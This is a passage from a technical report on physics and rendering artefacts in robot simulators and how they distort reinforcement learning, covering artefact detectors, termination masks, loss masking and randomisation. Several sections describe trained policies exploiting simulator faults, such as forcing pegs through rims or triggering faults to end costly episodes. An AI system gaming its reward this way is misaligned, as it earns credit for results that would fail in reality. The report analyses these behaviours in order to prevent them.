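| Largest jump in velocity | 19% | 62% |
| Deepest overlap | 13% | 34% |

The recall figures are rough, because the reviewer found only one missed artefact in 100 unflagged RoboLab episodes. SimuGuard's advantage over a simple speed limit also depends on where the limit is set. A speed limit tuned on the reviewer's labels reached an F1 of 41%, slightly above SimuGuard's 39%, though tuning and scoring on the same labels favours the speed limit. For a first pass over a new simulator, a speed limit may be nearly as good and takes a few lines of code.

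### Using such a tool during training

SimuGuard audits evaluation. Zhou and colleagues did not train a policy with it, and several things would change if someone did.

The computing time and storage needed for recording would matter more. In the simulator that runs the can task, recording adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms of computing to each 4 ms substep, or about 2 to 3 seconds per simulated second. In Isaac Sim it adds only 3% to 7% to the length of an episode, but those tests ran far fewer simulations at once than a typical training run. At about 100 bytes per substep, 10,000 parallel simulations would produce 250 MB of recordings for every simulated second.

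In an evaluation, a person can check a few hundred episodes and discard the false flags, but a training run may produce millions of episodes, so people could not review every flag. Training could also favour false motion just below 0.5 m/s, which would still earn reward if updates ignored every flagged event. A detector that works on finished policies might therefore miss more artefacts as training goes on.

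Reruns keep the recorded actions, which is right for judging a past episode. But a learning policy would have acted differently once the can stayed in the basket, so training on the rerun would pair new outcomes with actions chosen under the old physics.

A more practical use is to audit the simulator before training and fix the faults the audit finds. Changing one threshold in PhysX removed nearly all the artefacts on the five tasks without adding computation to any step. The same change wouldn't remove them everywhere. RoboDojo runs PhysX on a graphics processor, where PhysX uses different contact code, and the same kind of false contact occurs there for a reason Zhou and colleagues have not yet found.

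### Running the policy in a second simulator

Testing the trained policy can reveal artefacts that checks on the data missed. If a policy scores well in one physics engine and fails in another, it may depend on something peculiar to the first. Chen and colleagues could have tested their Bullet policy this way by running it in their own simulator, where a cylinder cannot end up inside the container's wall.

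The policy should choose its actions afresh in the second simulator rather than replay recorded ones, because small differences in contact add up during a replay. When Zhou and colleagues replayed recorded actions with the repaired threshold, 27 of the 197 episodes that had succeeded without an artefact failed.

A developer can check a single suspicious event by copying the state into another engine and running a few substeps. PhysX pushed the can out of a 20 mm overlap at 4.2 m/s, compared with 1.05 m/s in MuJoCo and 1.02 m/s in Bullet. Rerunning the event in another mode of the same engine may be enough. In one RoboDojo event, PhysX on the GPU detected a 13 mm overlap between a tube and a rack, and the tube left at 2.6 m/s. On the CPU, PhysX detected no overlap and the tube stayed below 0.6 m/s.

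Testing in a second simulator misses faults that both simulators share. It can also raise false alarms, since the two may model friction or motors differently without either having an artefact. A failure in the second simulator is therefore a reason to look at the recordings.

### Replacing the suspect frames

To test whether a policy uses an image artefact as a cue, a developer can replace the suspect images in recorded observations and see whether the policy's actions change. The best replacement is a correct image of the same moment. If a policy steers back towards the route for 80% of blurred images but only 35% of sharp images of the same positions, the blur must be influencing the steering.

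Blanking suspect images is easier, but the results are harder to interpret because the policy may react to the blankness itself. Blanking the same number of ordinary images gives a baseline. If the actions change for 40% of the suspect images and 38% of the ordinary ones, the test gives little evidence that the artefact affects the policy.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on a finished planner by replacing badly rebuilt vehicles, and found that the effect can be large.

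This test can miss an artefact that has already distorted the policy's training. In the crash example, the decision to drive into the queue comes before the false image appears, so replacing that image doesn't change the decision. A developer can examine the value function instead. If it assigns 20 to the images after a crash, but the rewards that follow add up to zero, those images are distorting the estimates.

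### Comparing with real runs

Real-world runs expose any harmful dependence on the simulator, whatever its cause, but they are slow. If an exploit makes a robot fail in 5% of attempts, a developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A failure also doesn't identify the fault, which could be an artefact, ordinary inaccuracy or a worn motor.

Zhou and colleagues checked their repair by ranking five models in the original engine, in the repaired engine and on a real two-armed robot. HyVLA ranked first in the original engine but fourth on the robot. The ranking in the repaired engine matched the one on the robot, apart from a tie, and the rank correlation between simulator and robot rose from 0.40 to 0.97.

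That is weak evidence on its own, because there were only five models, the top four were within 4 successes of each other in 30 real trials, and the researchers had trained each model further on real demonstrations before testing it on the robot. On RoboDojo, with eight models, removing artefacts left the correlation with real success at 0.81. Artefacts were rare in successful episodes there and did not explain the remaining disagreement.

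### Predicting where a policy will fail

Real tests are more useful if a developer can generalise from them to untested states. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early way to do this. It defines a blind spot as a simulator state that corresponds to at least one real state in which the trained policy's action is unacceptable. For example, a policy trained in a simulator without ambulances is not trained to pull over for one.

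An expert either corrects the policy as it acts or demonstrates the task. Both kinds of feedback are noisy. The policy can't distinguish some real states from each other, so an action that was acceptable ten times may be unacceptable the next time. When the expert's action differs from the policy's, both may be acceptable. The method estimates how often each kind of label is wrong, combines the labels for each state, and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in unvisited states. The policy can then request help where the predicted risk is high.

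The experiments used two simple games, with altered versions representing the real world. In a version of FlappyBird, a policy that never requested help averaged −316 points, and one that always requested it averaged 13. A policy using a classifier trained on a lenient expert's corrections averaged −125 and requested help in 14% of steps. In the other game, classifiers trained on randomly chosen states often had F1 scores above 0.8, but those trained on corrections scored about 0.5 to 0.6 because the feedback covered fewer kinds of state.

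These blind spots came from missing information, not from artefacts, and the method assumes that errors correlate with something the policy can observe. In the crash example, it would flag the approach to the queue, where the policy acts badly, but not the false training image that caused this behaviour. Later comparisons with real robots, by Kadian and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, score whole policies instead of individual states, so they don't provide such a map.

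### False alarms that remove genuine crashes

Many signs of an artefact also appear in real accidents, including contact between bodies, sudden changes in speed and cameras very close to surfaces. A car that hits a wall at 50 km/h and stops within 0.1 seconds loses 0.56 m/s every 4 ms, well above the 0.35 m/s threshold in SimuGuard's first stage. A check designed for a robot arm placing cans could therefore flag the crashes that a driving policy most needs to learn from.

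Suppose a training run of 100,000 drives contains 1,000 genuine crashes and 200 artefacts. A detector that finds 84% of the artefacts but also flags 30% of the crashes would remove 168 artefacts and 300 crashes. The policy would then be trained as if crashes were 30% rarer. The detector would also remove a larger share of violent crashes than of gentle ones, because violent crashes look more like artefacts.

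The RoboLab results show a similar bias in test scores. One policy succeeded in 28.1% of episodes. Dropping every flagged episode raised this to 29.9%. Removing only the share of flagged episodes estimated to be real artefacts gave 28.5%, so most of the increase came from discarding genuine failures.

Stricter rules raise fewer false alarms but miss more artefacts. On RoboDojo, ignoring flags for contacts shallower than 3 mm raised precision from 30% to 65% and kept the flags on 71% of the real artefacts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the flagged data, since deleting a genuine crash does more harm than sending it to a person for review.

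## Ending the episode before bad data arrive

A filter that mistakes genuine crashes for artefacts removes failures the policy needs to learn from. Developers can instead end the episode at the event after which the simulator's data become unreliable. Gao and colleagues do this in RAD when the car crashes or strays too far from the route. The crash and its penalty stay in the training data, so the learner still has examples of failure, unlike the learned simulators fitted to recordings with no falls.

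### What termination removes from the update

Learning code usually cuts off the future with a mask, a weight of zero or one:

target = reward + (1 − terminated) × discount × value of the next observation.

Here "terminated" is 1 if the episode terminated at that step and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, where a crash looks like clear road, termination lowers the target from 8 to the correct −10, whatever the image shows.

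Resetting the simulator at the crash also keeps out the stuck car's later images, which had lowered the estimate for real clear road.

Methods that combine several steps need another mask. They work backwards through the stored data and pass part of each step's correction to the step before:

Aₜ = rₜ + γ(1 − terminatedₜ)V(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ) + γλ(1 − endedₜ)Aₜ₊₁.

Aₜ estimates how much better the action turned out than expected, γ is the discount factor, and "ended" is 1 after either termination or truncation. *rl-triton* (2026), which presents fast code for such calculations, makes the same distinction. Termination and truncation both stop corrections from passing between episodes, but only termination sets the next value to zero.

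If a physics failure has corrupted the next observation, the code has to leave out the term that uses it. Multiplying that term by zero doesn't remove an undefined value, because 0 × NaN is still NaN.

Termination can also come too late. Suppose a robot has a camera on its front edge with a near clipping plane at 10 cm, and it approaches a wall at 5 cm per step. The wall disappears from the image one or two steps before contact, and the policy trains on those images. Ending the episode at 10 cm would exclude those images, but the robot would then never practise driving within 10 cm of a wall. Moving the near plane closer to the camera is a better solution here.

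### Crashes and simulator faults

A future return of zero is correct if the crash would also end the drive in reality, but wrong if the car is fine and only the renderer has failed.

Suppose a car earns 2 points per step on clear road, and a fault in the scene always breaks the image at a certain bridge. If the script terminates the drive there, a car n steps before the bridge can collect only

2 + 0.9 × 2 + … = 20(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

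A detour that earns 1.5 points per step is worth 15, while the road over the bridge is really worth 20. But if the turn-off is 13 steps or fewer before the bridge, the detour scores higher, so the policy learns to avoid a harmless bridge.

The mjlab framework includes an optional check that ends an episode when the physics state contains undefined or infinite numbers. According to mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting*, if these numbers appear exactly when the robot tries to grasp an object, the policy will never learn to grasp it. mjlab's *NaN Guard* calls the check "a band-aid, not a cure" and describes a tool that saves the states around the failure so that users can find its cause. Neither page includes an experiment on how much the check affects learning.

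The alternative is to truncate the episode and bootstrap from the last valid observation. The simplest way is to discard the step that produced the broken image and end the episode one step earlier. The target for the last remaining step is then 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, the correct value.

A developer could instead keep the last step and use the previous image in place of the broken one, but this makes the calculation circular. The value of the same image then appears on both sides:

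V = r + 0.9V, which gives V = 10r.

With a reward of 2, this happens to give the correct 20. If the car gets 5 points for reaching the bridge, the estimate moves towards 50, but the correct value is 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 23.

Discarding the step also causes a problem if every drive stops at the bridge, because no update then corrects the value of the last valid image. The network's estimate of that value comes from similar images instead. If the estimate is too high, the policy would favour actions that lead to that image, and the estimate would stay too high. Truncation therefore works best for occasional faults in places that other drives pass through normally.

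The script should classify an event by what happened to the vehicle, so a crash that also corrupts the image should count as termination.

### Where the distinction comes from

The case for treating the two endings differently comes from research on time limits. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues argue that if a task really lasts a fixed time, the policy should know how much time is left. If the limit only adds variety to the training data, they argue that the learner should keep bootstrapping when time runs out.

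With bootstrapping at the time limit, a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, trained in episodes of only 200 steps but learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball pushed a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the policy trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard one. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later reported significant improvements from the same change, especially for simulated robots that often reached the time limit.

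A policy that treats the time limit as a real ending can learn behaviour that only makes sense just before it. When the Hopper policy could take its 300-step limit into account, it learned to throw itself forwards at the last moment to gain distance, although it would have fallen if the simulation had continued. *Gymnasium* (2024) gives the example of a racing car, which should plan for an exact number of laps if the final lap is a termination but drive as though the race will continue if it is a truncation.

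Pardo and colleagues say their method applies to any early ending that is not part of the task. That would include an ending caused by a rendering fault, but their experiments covered only time limits. They also point out that the method needs reliable value estimates, which are missing in the bridge example if no drive gets past the bridge.

### Which observation the learning code receives

A learner can't bootstrap after truncation unless it receives the right observation, and automatic resets often replace that observation. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes three ways in which Gymnasium can handle resets when many simulations run in parallel:

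- In next-step mode, the default, the program returns the final observation and resets the simulation on the next call. The learning code must discard that extra step, because it joins the end of one episode to the start of another.
- In same-step mode, the program resets immediately and returns the first observation of the new episode. It stores the final observation of the old one separately, as `final_obs`.
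- In disabled mode, the training code has to perform the reset itself.

According to pseudo-rnd-thoughts in *The Value of Autoresetting*, next-step mode wastes one step per episode but can run faster when resets are slow. Developers can't always choose the mode. For example, the ManiSkill robot simulator fixes it to same-step in *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium*.

Other libraries have also lost the final observation. In *Preserve terminal observation in BraxAutoResetWrapper for truncation bootstrap*, dparikh79 (2026) reported that the reset code in MuJoCo Playground, Google DeepMind's robot-learning library, overwrites the final observation with the first one of the new episode. Learning code would then use the wrong value at every truncation. If the last image has a value of 20 but the car's starting position has a value of only 12, the target becomes 2 + 0.9 × 12 =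 12.8 instead of 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20.

A maintainer called the report "a really good catch" but noted that the learning code would also have to use the saved observation. The discussion includes no measurements of trained policies, and the proposed change was still open in May 2026.

Isaac Lab's automatic resets also lose the final observation, and TorchRL can put NaN in its place. lin-erica (2026) reported that the NaN causes errors in multi-step calculations and proposed using the current observation instead. After truncation, this is the same circular substitution as in the bridge example, so it is accurate only if the last reward was typical.

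After a rendering fault, even a library that saves the final observation correctly will save the broken image. The script therefore also has to keep the previous observation and give that to the learner instead.

### When ending early pays

An early ending can be attractive if the policy loses points on every step. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, and the discount factor is 0.99. With n steps left, continuing costs

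1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ = 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ).

A robot that crashes loses 10 points and ends the episode. With 10 steps left, driving on loses 9.6 points, so the robot should continue. With 50 steps left, driving on loses 39.5 points, so crashing immediately gives a better score.

The crash penalty has to be larger than the total the robot would lose by continuing. A penalty of 100 would be enough at any distance, because losing 1 point per step forever adds up to a discounted loss of 100. A reward for reaching the goal also helps. With 50 steps left, a reward of 50 on arrival makes continuing worth about −9, slightly better than crashing. But early in training the robot rarely reaches the goal, so its value estimates may not yet include that reward.

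If the script records a simulator fault as termination, the robot can trigger the fault to stop losing points, without a penalty. The robot would then learn to seek out the fault, whereas the car that earned 2 points per step learned to avoid it. Truncation with a sound value estimate removes both incentives because it credits the robot with the estimated value of continuing.

The policy that learned to end its imagined episodes almost at once, in Singh's audit of learned simulators, was responding to a similar incentive.

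### Continuing after a collision

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* that ending every episode at the first collision also takes the robot away from difficult obstacles just when it most needs practice with them. They trained robots to reach a goal using lidar and separated the collision penalty from the reset.

The robot loses 10 points for every collision, and each collision counts as termination in the update, but the robot stays in the same scene with the same goal. The simulator resets only when the robot reaches the goal, runs out of time, or uses up its collision budget, K. With K = 2, the simulator resets after the second collision.

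The training code leaves out the first step after a collision unless that step causes another collision. Without this rule, the learner could assign value to positions the robot reached only by continuing after a crash. In tests, any collision counts as a failure.

Wang and colleagues first trained policies in Stage, a robot simulator, for 50,000 steps per run. They repeated each version of the training ten times and tested every policy on 50 navigation tasks. The table shows the average results at the end of training.

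| Training | Success, training layout | Success, new layout | Average episode length, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after every collision | 93% | 74% | 82 steps |
| Collision budget of 2 | 96% | 80% | 51 steps |

The difference was larger early in training. With a budget of 2, policies reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% in at least 36.7% fewer steps. The same pattern appeared in Isaac Lab, where 512 simulations ran in parallel.

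Larger budgets worked less well. With K = 50, the success rate stayed below that of immediate resets throughout training. Wang and colleagues suggest that a stuck robot fills the training data with near-identical collisions. They tried removing collisions in which the robot's heading had changed by less than 3° since the previous one, which eliminated 94% of collisions with K = 50. This also narrowed the spread in final success across budgets from 9.4 to 4.6 percentage points in the new layout, so the choice of budget mattered less.

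They also ran policies on two wheeled robots and a four-legged one, in a narrow passage and three cluttered offices. The policies trained with K = 2 reached their goals, while those trained with immediate resets got stuck or hit obstacles. The paper describes individual runs but gives no success rates, so the real-world evidence is much weaker than the simulation evidence.

The experiments also don't show why continuing an episode after a collision helps. A robot that stays in the scene gathers more data near obstacles, but starting some ordinary episodes close to obstacles might bring the same benefit. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

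### When the data after contact are good enough

Continuing an episode after a collision makes sense only if the sensors still work correctly. Wang and colleagues do not report checking this, but their robots may have been a favourable case. A lidar near the middle of a robot is still outside the wall when the robot's edge touches it, while a camera on the front edge may already be inside the wall.

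The training code would not fully protect the learner from false scans. Suppose a scan shows open space after the robot has hit a wall, and the robot drives forwards and collides again. The code stores this second collision, so the learner gets a reward of −10 for driving into apparently open space. If this happens often, the policy could become too cautious in places that really are open. If the robot instead completes one step without colliding, the code drops that step but stores the following ones, even if the scans are still wrong.

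The choice of update and the decision to reset are therefore separate:

| Event | Next value in the update | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, with correct data afterwards | Zero | Continue, with a small collision budget |
| Crash, with unreliable data afterwards | Zero | Reset |
| Simulator fault, vehicle unharmed | Estimate for the last valid observation | Reset |
| Time limit in an ongoing task | Estimate for the final observation | Reset |

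A developer can check the sensors by placing the robot against a wall at several angles and comparing its readings with distances calculated from the scene's geometry. The motion also has to be correct, because if the physics engine pushes the robot through the wall, continuing the episode could reward it for progress that no real robot could make.

The update need not treat a light bump as the end of the episode if a real robot would survive it. The script can deduct a penalty and keep bootstrapping, so that the policy learns to back away and carry on. This also requires correct sensor data, because the target now includes the value of the observation after the bump.

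Ending episodes more often also produces more stale frames under Isaac Lab's default settings. Developers who end episodes more often while training a camera-based policy should turn on the extra renders after a reset or leave each episode's first image out of training.

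## Filtering, weighting and randomising training data

Ending the episode works well when the bad data follow a clear event such as a crash. Other faults are too small or brief to justify ending it. For example, a depth image may have a hole in one corner for a single step, or two parts may overlap slightly during an otherwise good attempt. Developers can keep such an episode and give its faulty part less weight, or vary the fault enough that a policy can't rely on it.

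### The masked update

For each sample in a batch, the learning program computes a loss, the number that the update tries to reduce. Normally it averages these losses. A masked update averages only the ones it trusts:

L = Σ mᵢ ℓᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss of sample i, and mᵢ is its validity weight, which is 1 for sound data, 0 for faulty data and between 0 and 1 for doubtful data.

Suppose four samples have losses of 1, 1, 2 and 40, and the last comes from a broken image. The plain average is 11, almost all of it due to the broken image. Masking gives that image a weight of 0 and divides by the sum of the weights, so the average becomes 4 / 3 = 1.33. Dividing by 4 instead would give 1, and the update would become weaker whenever the simulator produced more faults. However, if only 2 of 1,000 samples are valid, dividing by the sum of the weights makes the whole update depend on those two,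 and if none are valid, the program divides zero by zero. It is safer to skip such a batch.

Masking a sample removes only that sample's loss. In the crash example, masking the step that starts from the false image of clear road stops it from lowering the value of real clear road. But the crash step still bootstraps from that image, so the crash still scores 8 instead of −10. Masking the crash step as well would remove the penalty, so terminating the episode at the crash works better.

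### Pixels, sensors, steps and episodes

A developer also has to choose how much to mask.

| Unit | Fault it suits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | A wall missing from part of a depth image | The policy can see the hole and use it as a cue |
| Sensor | A stale camera image beside correct joint readings | The policy has to act without that sensor |
| Step | An overlap that lasts one step | The step before still uses the bad observation |
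| Episode | A can thrown out of a basket | Many sound steps disappear too |

A learned simulator that predicts images has a loss for every pixel, so bad pixels can be left out of the total. A policy usually has one loss per step, so masking a pixel means replacing its value in the input. The replacement should resemble what the real sensor produces. Many depth cameras, for example, return zero where they have no reading, and a policy trained on zeros in ordinary scenes as well as near walls is less likely to treat them as a sign of a wall.

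Masking whole episodes is the simplest option but wastes the most data. If a fault affects one step in 1,000 at random and episodes last 500 steps, about 39% of episodes contain at least one fault. Masking them all would discard 39% of the data to remove the 0.1% of steps that are faulty.

### Protecting the policy's memory

A recurrent policy updates its memory h with each observation:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ).

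A bad frame changes the memory, which affects every later action. For example, a very simple memory might keep 90% of its old value and add 10% of the new reading. If a robot is 1 m from a wall and one false reading gives 30 m, the memory jumps from 1 m to 3.9 m, and after ten correct readings it is still at 2.0 m. Masking the loss at the bad step does not fix those ten later steps, where the observations are valid but the memory is still wrong.

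The remedy is to leave the memory unchanged during the bad frame:

hₜ = mₜ f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ) + (1 − mₜ) hₜ₋₁.

The program must remove undefined numbers before it applies this formula, for the same reason as in the termination mask. It must also use the same rule when collecting data and when learning from them. PPO, a common training method, compares the probability of each action under the new policy with its probability when the robot took it. If the memory was contaminated during collection but clean during the update, those probabilities differ before any learning takes place.

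Some policies instead read a fixed window of recent observations. The policy in *Blind Precise Assembly* (Bronars, Park and colleagues, 2026) reads the last 30, or 0.6 seconds. A bad frame would affect 30 decisions and then drop out of the window completely. All these rules follow from how the updates work, but it would take an experiment to find out how much each one matters for a trained robot.

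### IndustReal's rule for overlapping parts

*IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed test of filtering and weighting described here. The team trained a robot arm to assemble small parts, including pegs 8 to 16 mm wide that fit their holes with 0.5 to 0.6 mm of clearance. With so little clearance, their simulator could not avoid some false overlap between parts, and a policy could gain reward by pushing the peg partly through the rim of the hole.

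For each episode, their program checks how far the peg has sunk into the other part:

1. It samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg.
2. It converts their positions to the coordinates of the part with the hole.
3. It finds the closest point on that part's surface for each of them.
4. If a sampled point lies inside the solid material, it records the depth.
5. It returns the greatest depth, d.

Tang and colleagues call the training rule based on this check a simulation-aware policy update. It drops the episode's return from the update if d is more than 1 mm. Otherwise it multiplies the return by

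1 − tanh(d / ε),

where ε sets the tolerance. With ε = 1 mm, for example, an overlap of 0.1 mm leaves 90% of the return, 0.5 mm leaves 54% and 0.9 mm leaves 28%. The paper is inconsistent about d, which is the maximum depth in the main text but the mean depth in the list of rewards. If one corner of the peg sinks in by 2 mm while most points stay outside, the two versions could give very different results.

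They compared the full rule with each half of it and with no rule at all.

| Strategy | Overlap above 1 mm | Overlap below 1 mm | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Full return | Full return | 40% or less |
| Filter only | Dropped | Full return | 40% or less |
| Weight only | Scaled return | Scaled return | 40% or less |
| Filter and weight | Dropped | Scaled return | 84.9% to 87.6% |

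Each figure comes from tests with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. The range in the last row runs from counting only successes with less than 0.5 mm of overlap to counting all successes. The two ends are less than 3 points apart, so few of this policy's successes relied on deeper overlap. The paper mentions seeds only for testing, so it is unclear whether the researchers trained each strategy more than once. If they didn't, a lucky or unlucky training run could explain part of the gap.

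### Why the combination might work

The formula in the paper lowers the return when overlaps are large, rather than reducing the weight of that experience in the loss. NVIDIA's *Transferring Industrial Robot Assembly Tasks from Simulation to Reality*, a plain-language account of the project, describes the rule as giving such experience less weight, which makes it sound like the masked update above.

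Suppose ordinary attempts return 6 on average, and an attempt that exploits a 2 mm overlap returns 10. At ε = 1 mm, the exploit's weight is 0.04. If the weight multiplies the loss, the exploit's 4-point advantage over the average shrinks to 0.16, so the update still encourages it slightly. If the weight multiplies the return, the 10 becomes 0.4, which is 5.6 points below average, so the update discourages the exploit.

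This works only if returns are positive, because scaling a return of −10 to −0.4 would reward the overlap. In IndustReal, the main reward for inserting pegs is the negative logarithm of the average distance between the peg's surface and its target position. With distances in metres, the reward is positive whenever the average is below 1 m.

Tang and colleagues don't test why the combination did best, but one plausible explanation is that the 1 mm limit is nearly twice the clearance. Filtering alone gives full reward for overlaps just under the limit, so the policy can still gain by cutting through the rim. Weighting alone gives a return near zero to good attempts in which the simulator briefly went wrong. The combination discourages shallow overlap and ignores the deep cases, where the simulation is least informative. This doesn't really explain why neither method got above 40% by itself,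 though, and repeating the experiment with several training runs per strategy would be more useful than any such explanation.

### From simulation to real assembly

The policies worked on a real arm without further training. In the insertion tests, people placed the part loosely in the gripper. The robot had no force sensor and received a target position with up to 2 mm of random error in each horizontal direction.

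| Parts | Full insertions | Insertions after the robot also picked up and moved the part |
|---|---|---|
| Pegs | 46 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Gears | 37 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Electrical plugs, unseen in training | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Most failures came from parts slipping in the gripper or wedging in the hole. The results show that a policy trained with the overlap rule can transfer, but not that the rule was the reason, because Tang and colleagues compared the four strategies only in simulation. The system also used a new reward for alignment, a training schedule that gradually removed the easiest starting positions, and a method for correcting the arm's steady errors.

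Later projects have kept some of this approach. *AutoMate* (2024), by some of the same researchers, covers 100 pairs of parts. It starts from a reimplementation of IndustReal's reinforcement learning and keeps a reward term that penalises simulation error. Most of the models in the collection it draws on overlapped even when correctly assembled, so a strict overlap filter could have discarded every success. To fix this, the researchers placed each pair in its assembled position and moved the surface points of one part until there was a 0.5 mm gap all round.

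Other work relies more on force and real-world practice. *FORGE* (2024) combines randomised physics with a limit on contact force. *SPARR* (2026) puts the typical real-world success of simulation-trained assembly policies at up to about 80% and trains a correction on the real robot to close the gap. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports 95.0% success on eight unseen real insertion tasks after training only in simulation on a hexagonal peg. Its smallest nominal clearance was 0.02 mm, far tighter than IndustReal's. IndustReal's success rates are therefore no longer a good guide to what simulation training can achieve. Its comparison of update rules is still useful, because success rates for whole systems on different parts can't show which rule is best.

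### What a pure filter leaves out

A filter that drops every episode with a fault also drops the evidence that exploiting the fault is a bad idea.

Suppose a robot can insert a peg in two ways. Careful alignment succeeds half the time. Forcing the peg through the rim always succeeds in simulation but never on a real robot. A success earns 1 point and a failure earns 0, and the policy currently forces the peg in 40% of attempts.

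Without a filter, the average return is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. Forced attempts score 0.3 above average, so the policy learns to force the peg more often.

A perfect filter leaves only the careful attempts, whose average score is 0.5. Half score 0.5 above that average and half 0.5 below, so the updates to the choice between the two methods cancel out. The policy may get better at aligning, but nothing lowers the 40%. The training log shows 50% success, while the real robot would succeed 30% of the time.

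If the developer keeps the forced attempts and scores them 0, the average falls to 0.3. Careful attempts then score 0.2 above the average and forced ones 0.3 below it, so the policy learns to stop forcing the peg.

A low score is wrong, however, if the policy did nothing to cause the fault. Penalising the can that PhysX threw out of the basket would have taught the robot to avoid a correct placement. Developers might sensibly drop episodes in which a fault hurts the policy and penalise those in which it helps. To tell them apart, they could compare the returns of flagged and unflagged episodes from similar starting positions. If the flagged episodes score higher, the policy probably benefits from the fault.

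Filtering also changes the mix of situations in the data. If half the attempts start with the peg upright and half with it tilted, the filter might flag 10% of the upright attempts and 60% of the tilted ones, because tilted pegs touch the rim more.

| Start | Attempts | Kept | Success among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Tilted | 50 | 20 | 30% |

Upright starts now make up 69% of the data, up from 50%. The success rate over the kept attempts is about 72%, compared with 60% for an even mix. The policy also gets less than half as much practice on tilted pegs as on upright ones.

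When a filter removes a larger share of one kind of attempt than another, dividing each remaining attempt's weight by the fraction of its kind that was kept restores the balance. If the filter keeps 45 of 50 upright attempts and 20 of 50 tilted ones, each upright attempt gets a weight of 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 and each tilted one gets 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, so each group counts as 50 again. But the 20 remaining tilted attempts must also represent the 30 that were removed. If the filter removed every attempt tilted more than 10°, no weighting can replace them, and the simulator needs repair.

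### Randomising what exists only in the simulator

Randomisation leaves the artefact in the data but makes it unreliable. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) argues for this approach in robots whose controllers are produced by artificial evolution. In artificial evolution, a program scores many controllers over several trials each, keeps the best and makes altered copies of them.

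Jakobi divides a simulation into a base set and implementation aspects. The base set consists of the interactions the designer deliberately models on reality, such as how a wheel responds to its motor. Implementation aspects are everything else, included only because the simulation needs some value or rule to run. If implementation aspects change at random from trial to trial, a controller that depends on them will do well in some trials and badly in others, so only controllers that ignore them score well every time. The base set should vary too, but only by about as much as the designer's model might be wrong.

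The variation has to happen between trials as well as within them. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers in simulation with more sensor and motor noise than the real robot had. Some controllers came to use the extra noise, and these did well in simulation but failed badly on the robot. The noise was random from moment to moment but present in every trial, so a controller could depend on it. A simulated robot might, for instance, use random jitter to get out of a corner.

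Jakobi tested the argument on a Khepera, a wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a light on one side and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulation contained no junction. After a set distance, the program moved the robot from one straight corridor to the middle of another, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that part of the wall unreliable. In some trials they were at their maximum, in others low, and in others random. Jakobi also varied the corridor's width between 13 and 23 cm, and its length before the junction between 40 and 60 cm.

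According to Jakobi, controllers that were reliable in this crude simulation behaved very robustly in the real maze. The same method worked for a second robot that had to tell a triangle from a square. Jakobi presents it as a working method rather than a proven law, and warns that implementation aspects can be hard to spot and that too much variation may stop any good controller from evolving.

In domain randomisation, the modern form of this idea, developers draw new textures, masses, friction values or delays for different episodes or parallel simulations. Bronars and colleagues draw new contact settings at every reset, including a value between about 3.5 and 7 ms for MuJoCo's contact time constant. A policy shouldn't depend on the constant's exact value, because it corresponds only loosely to a real material.

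Their robot inserts pegs without a camera or force sensor, using only the movement of its own joints. It succeeded in 173 of 237 real trials (73%) with eight pegs. On three pegs outside the training range, its success rate was between 66% and 72%. This is recent evidence that a policy trained on heavily randomised contact can work on hardware, but the real trials didn't compare training methods, so they don't show how much the randomisation contributed. Randomising the physics isn't always necessary. Tang and colleagues randomised positions and added sensor noise but deliberately left the physics fixed because they thought they knew it well enough.

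### Artefacts that stay informative

Jakobi's argument requires that the different versions of an artefact have nothing in common. An artefact that always follows a crash fails this condition, because its timing stays the same however much its appearance varies.

Suppose every crash in a simulator leaves a tear in the camera image, and the developer randomises the tear's colour and shape. The tear still appears only after crashes, so the policy can use any tear to detect a crash. If it learns to reverse when a tear appears, it may stay put after a real crash, which leaves the image intact.

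Adding fake tears to 2% of the other steps helps less than one might expect. The probability that a tear means a crash is then

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02), or about 51%,

still 25 times the ordinary crash rate. The tear becomes useless as a cue only if it is equally common with and without a crash. If every crash image has one, every other image would need one too. The developer could instead render most crash images correctly, but someone who can do that might as well correct them all.

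Randomisation is even less effective against the false image of clear road. New textures change both the real road and the false one, so the crash still looks like a way through. Randomisation also fails when false motion persists despite the variation. For example, PhysX ejected a can ten times heavier almost as often as the original.

### The cost of repair at the source

Correcting the simulator avoids all these side effects but may slow it down. Filtering wastes computing time too, because it discards episodes that have already been simulated. If a filter drops 30% of episodes, a corrected simulator that makes every episode usable can take up to 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as long per episode and still produce as much usable data per hour. This comparison excludes the bias that filtering adds, which is another reason to correct the simulator.

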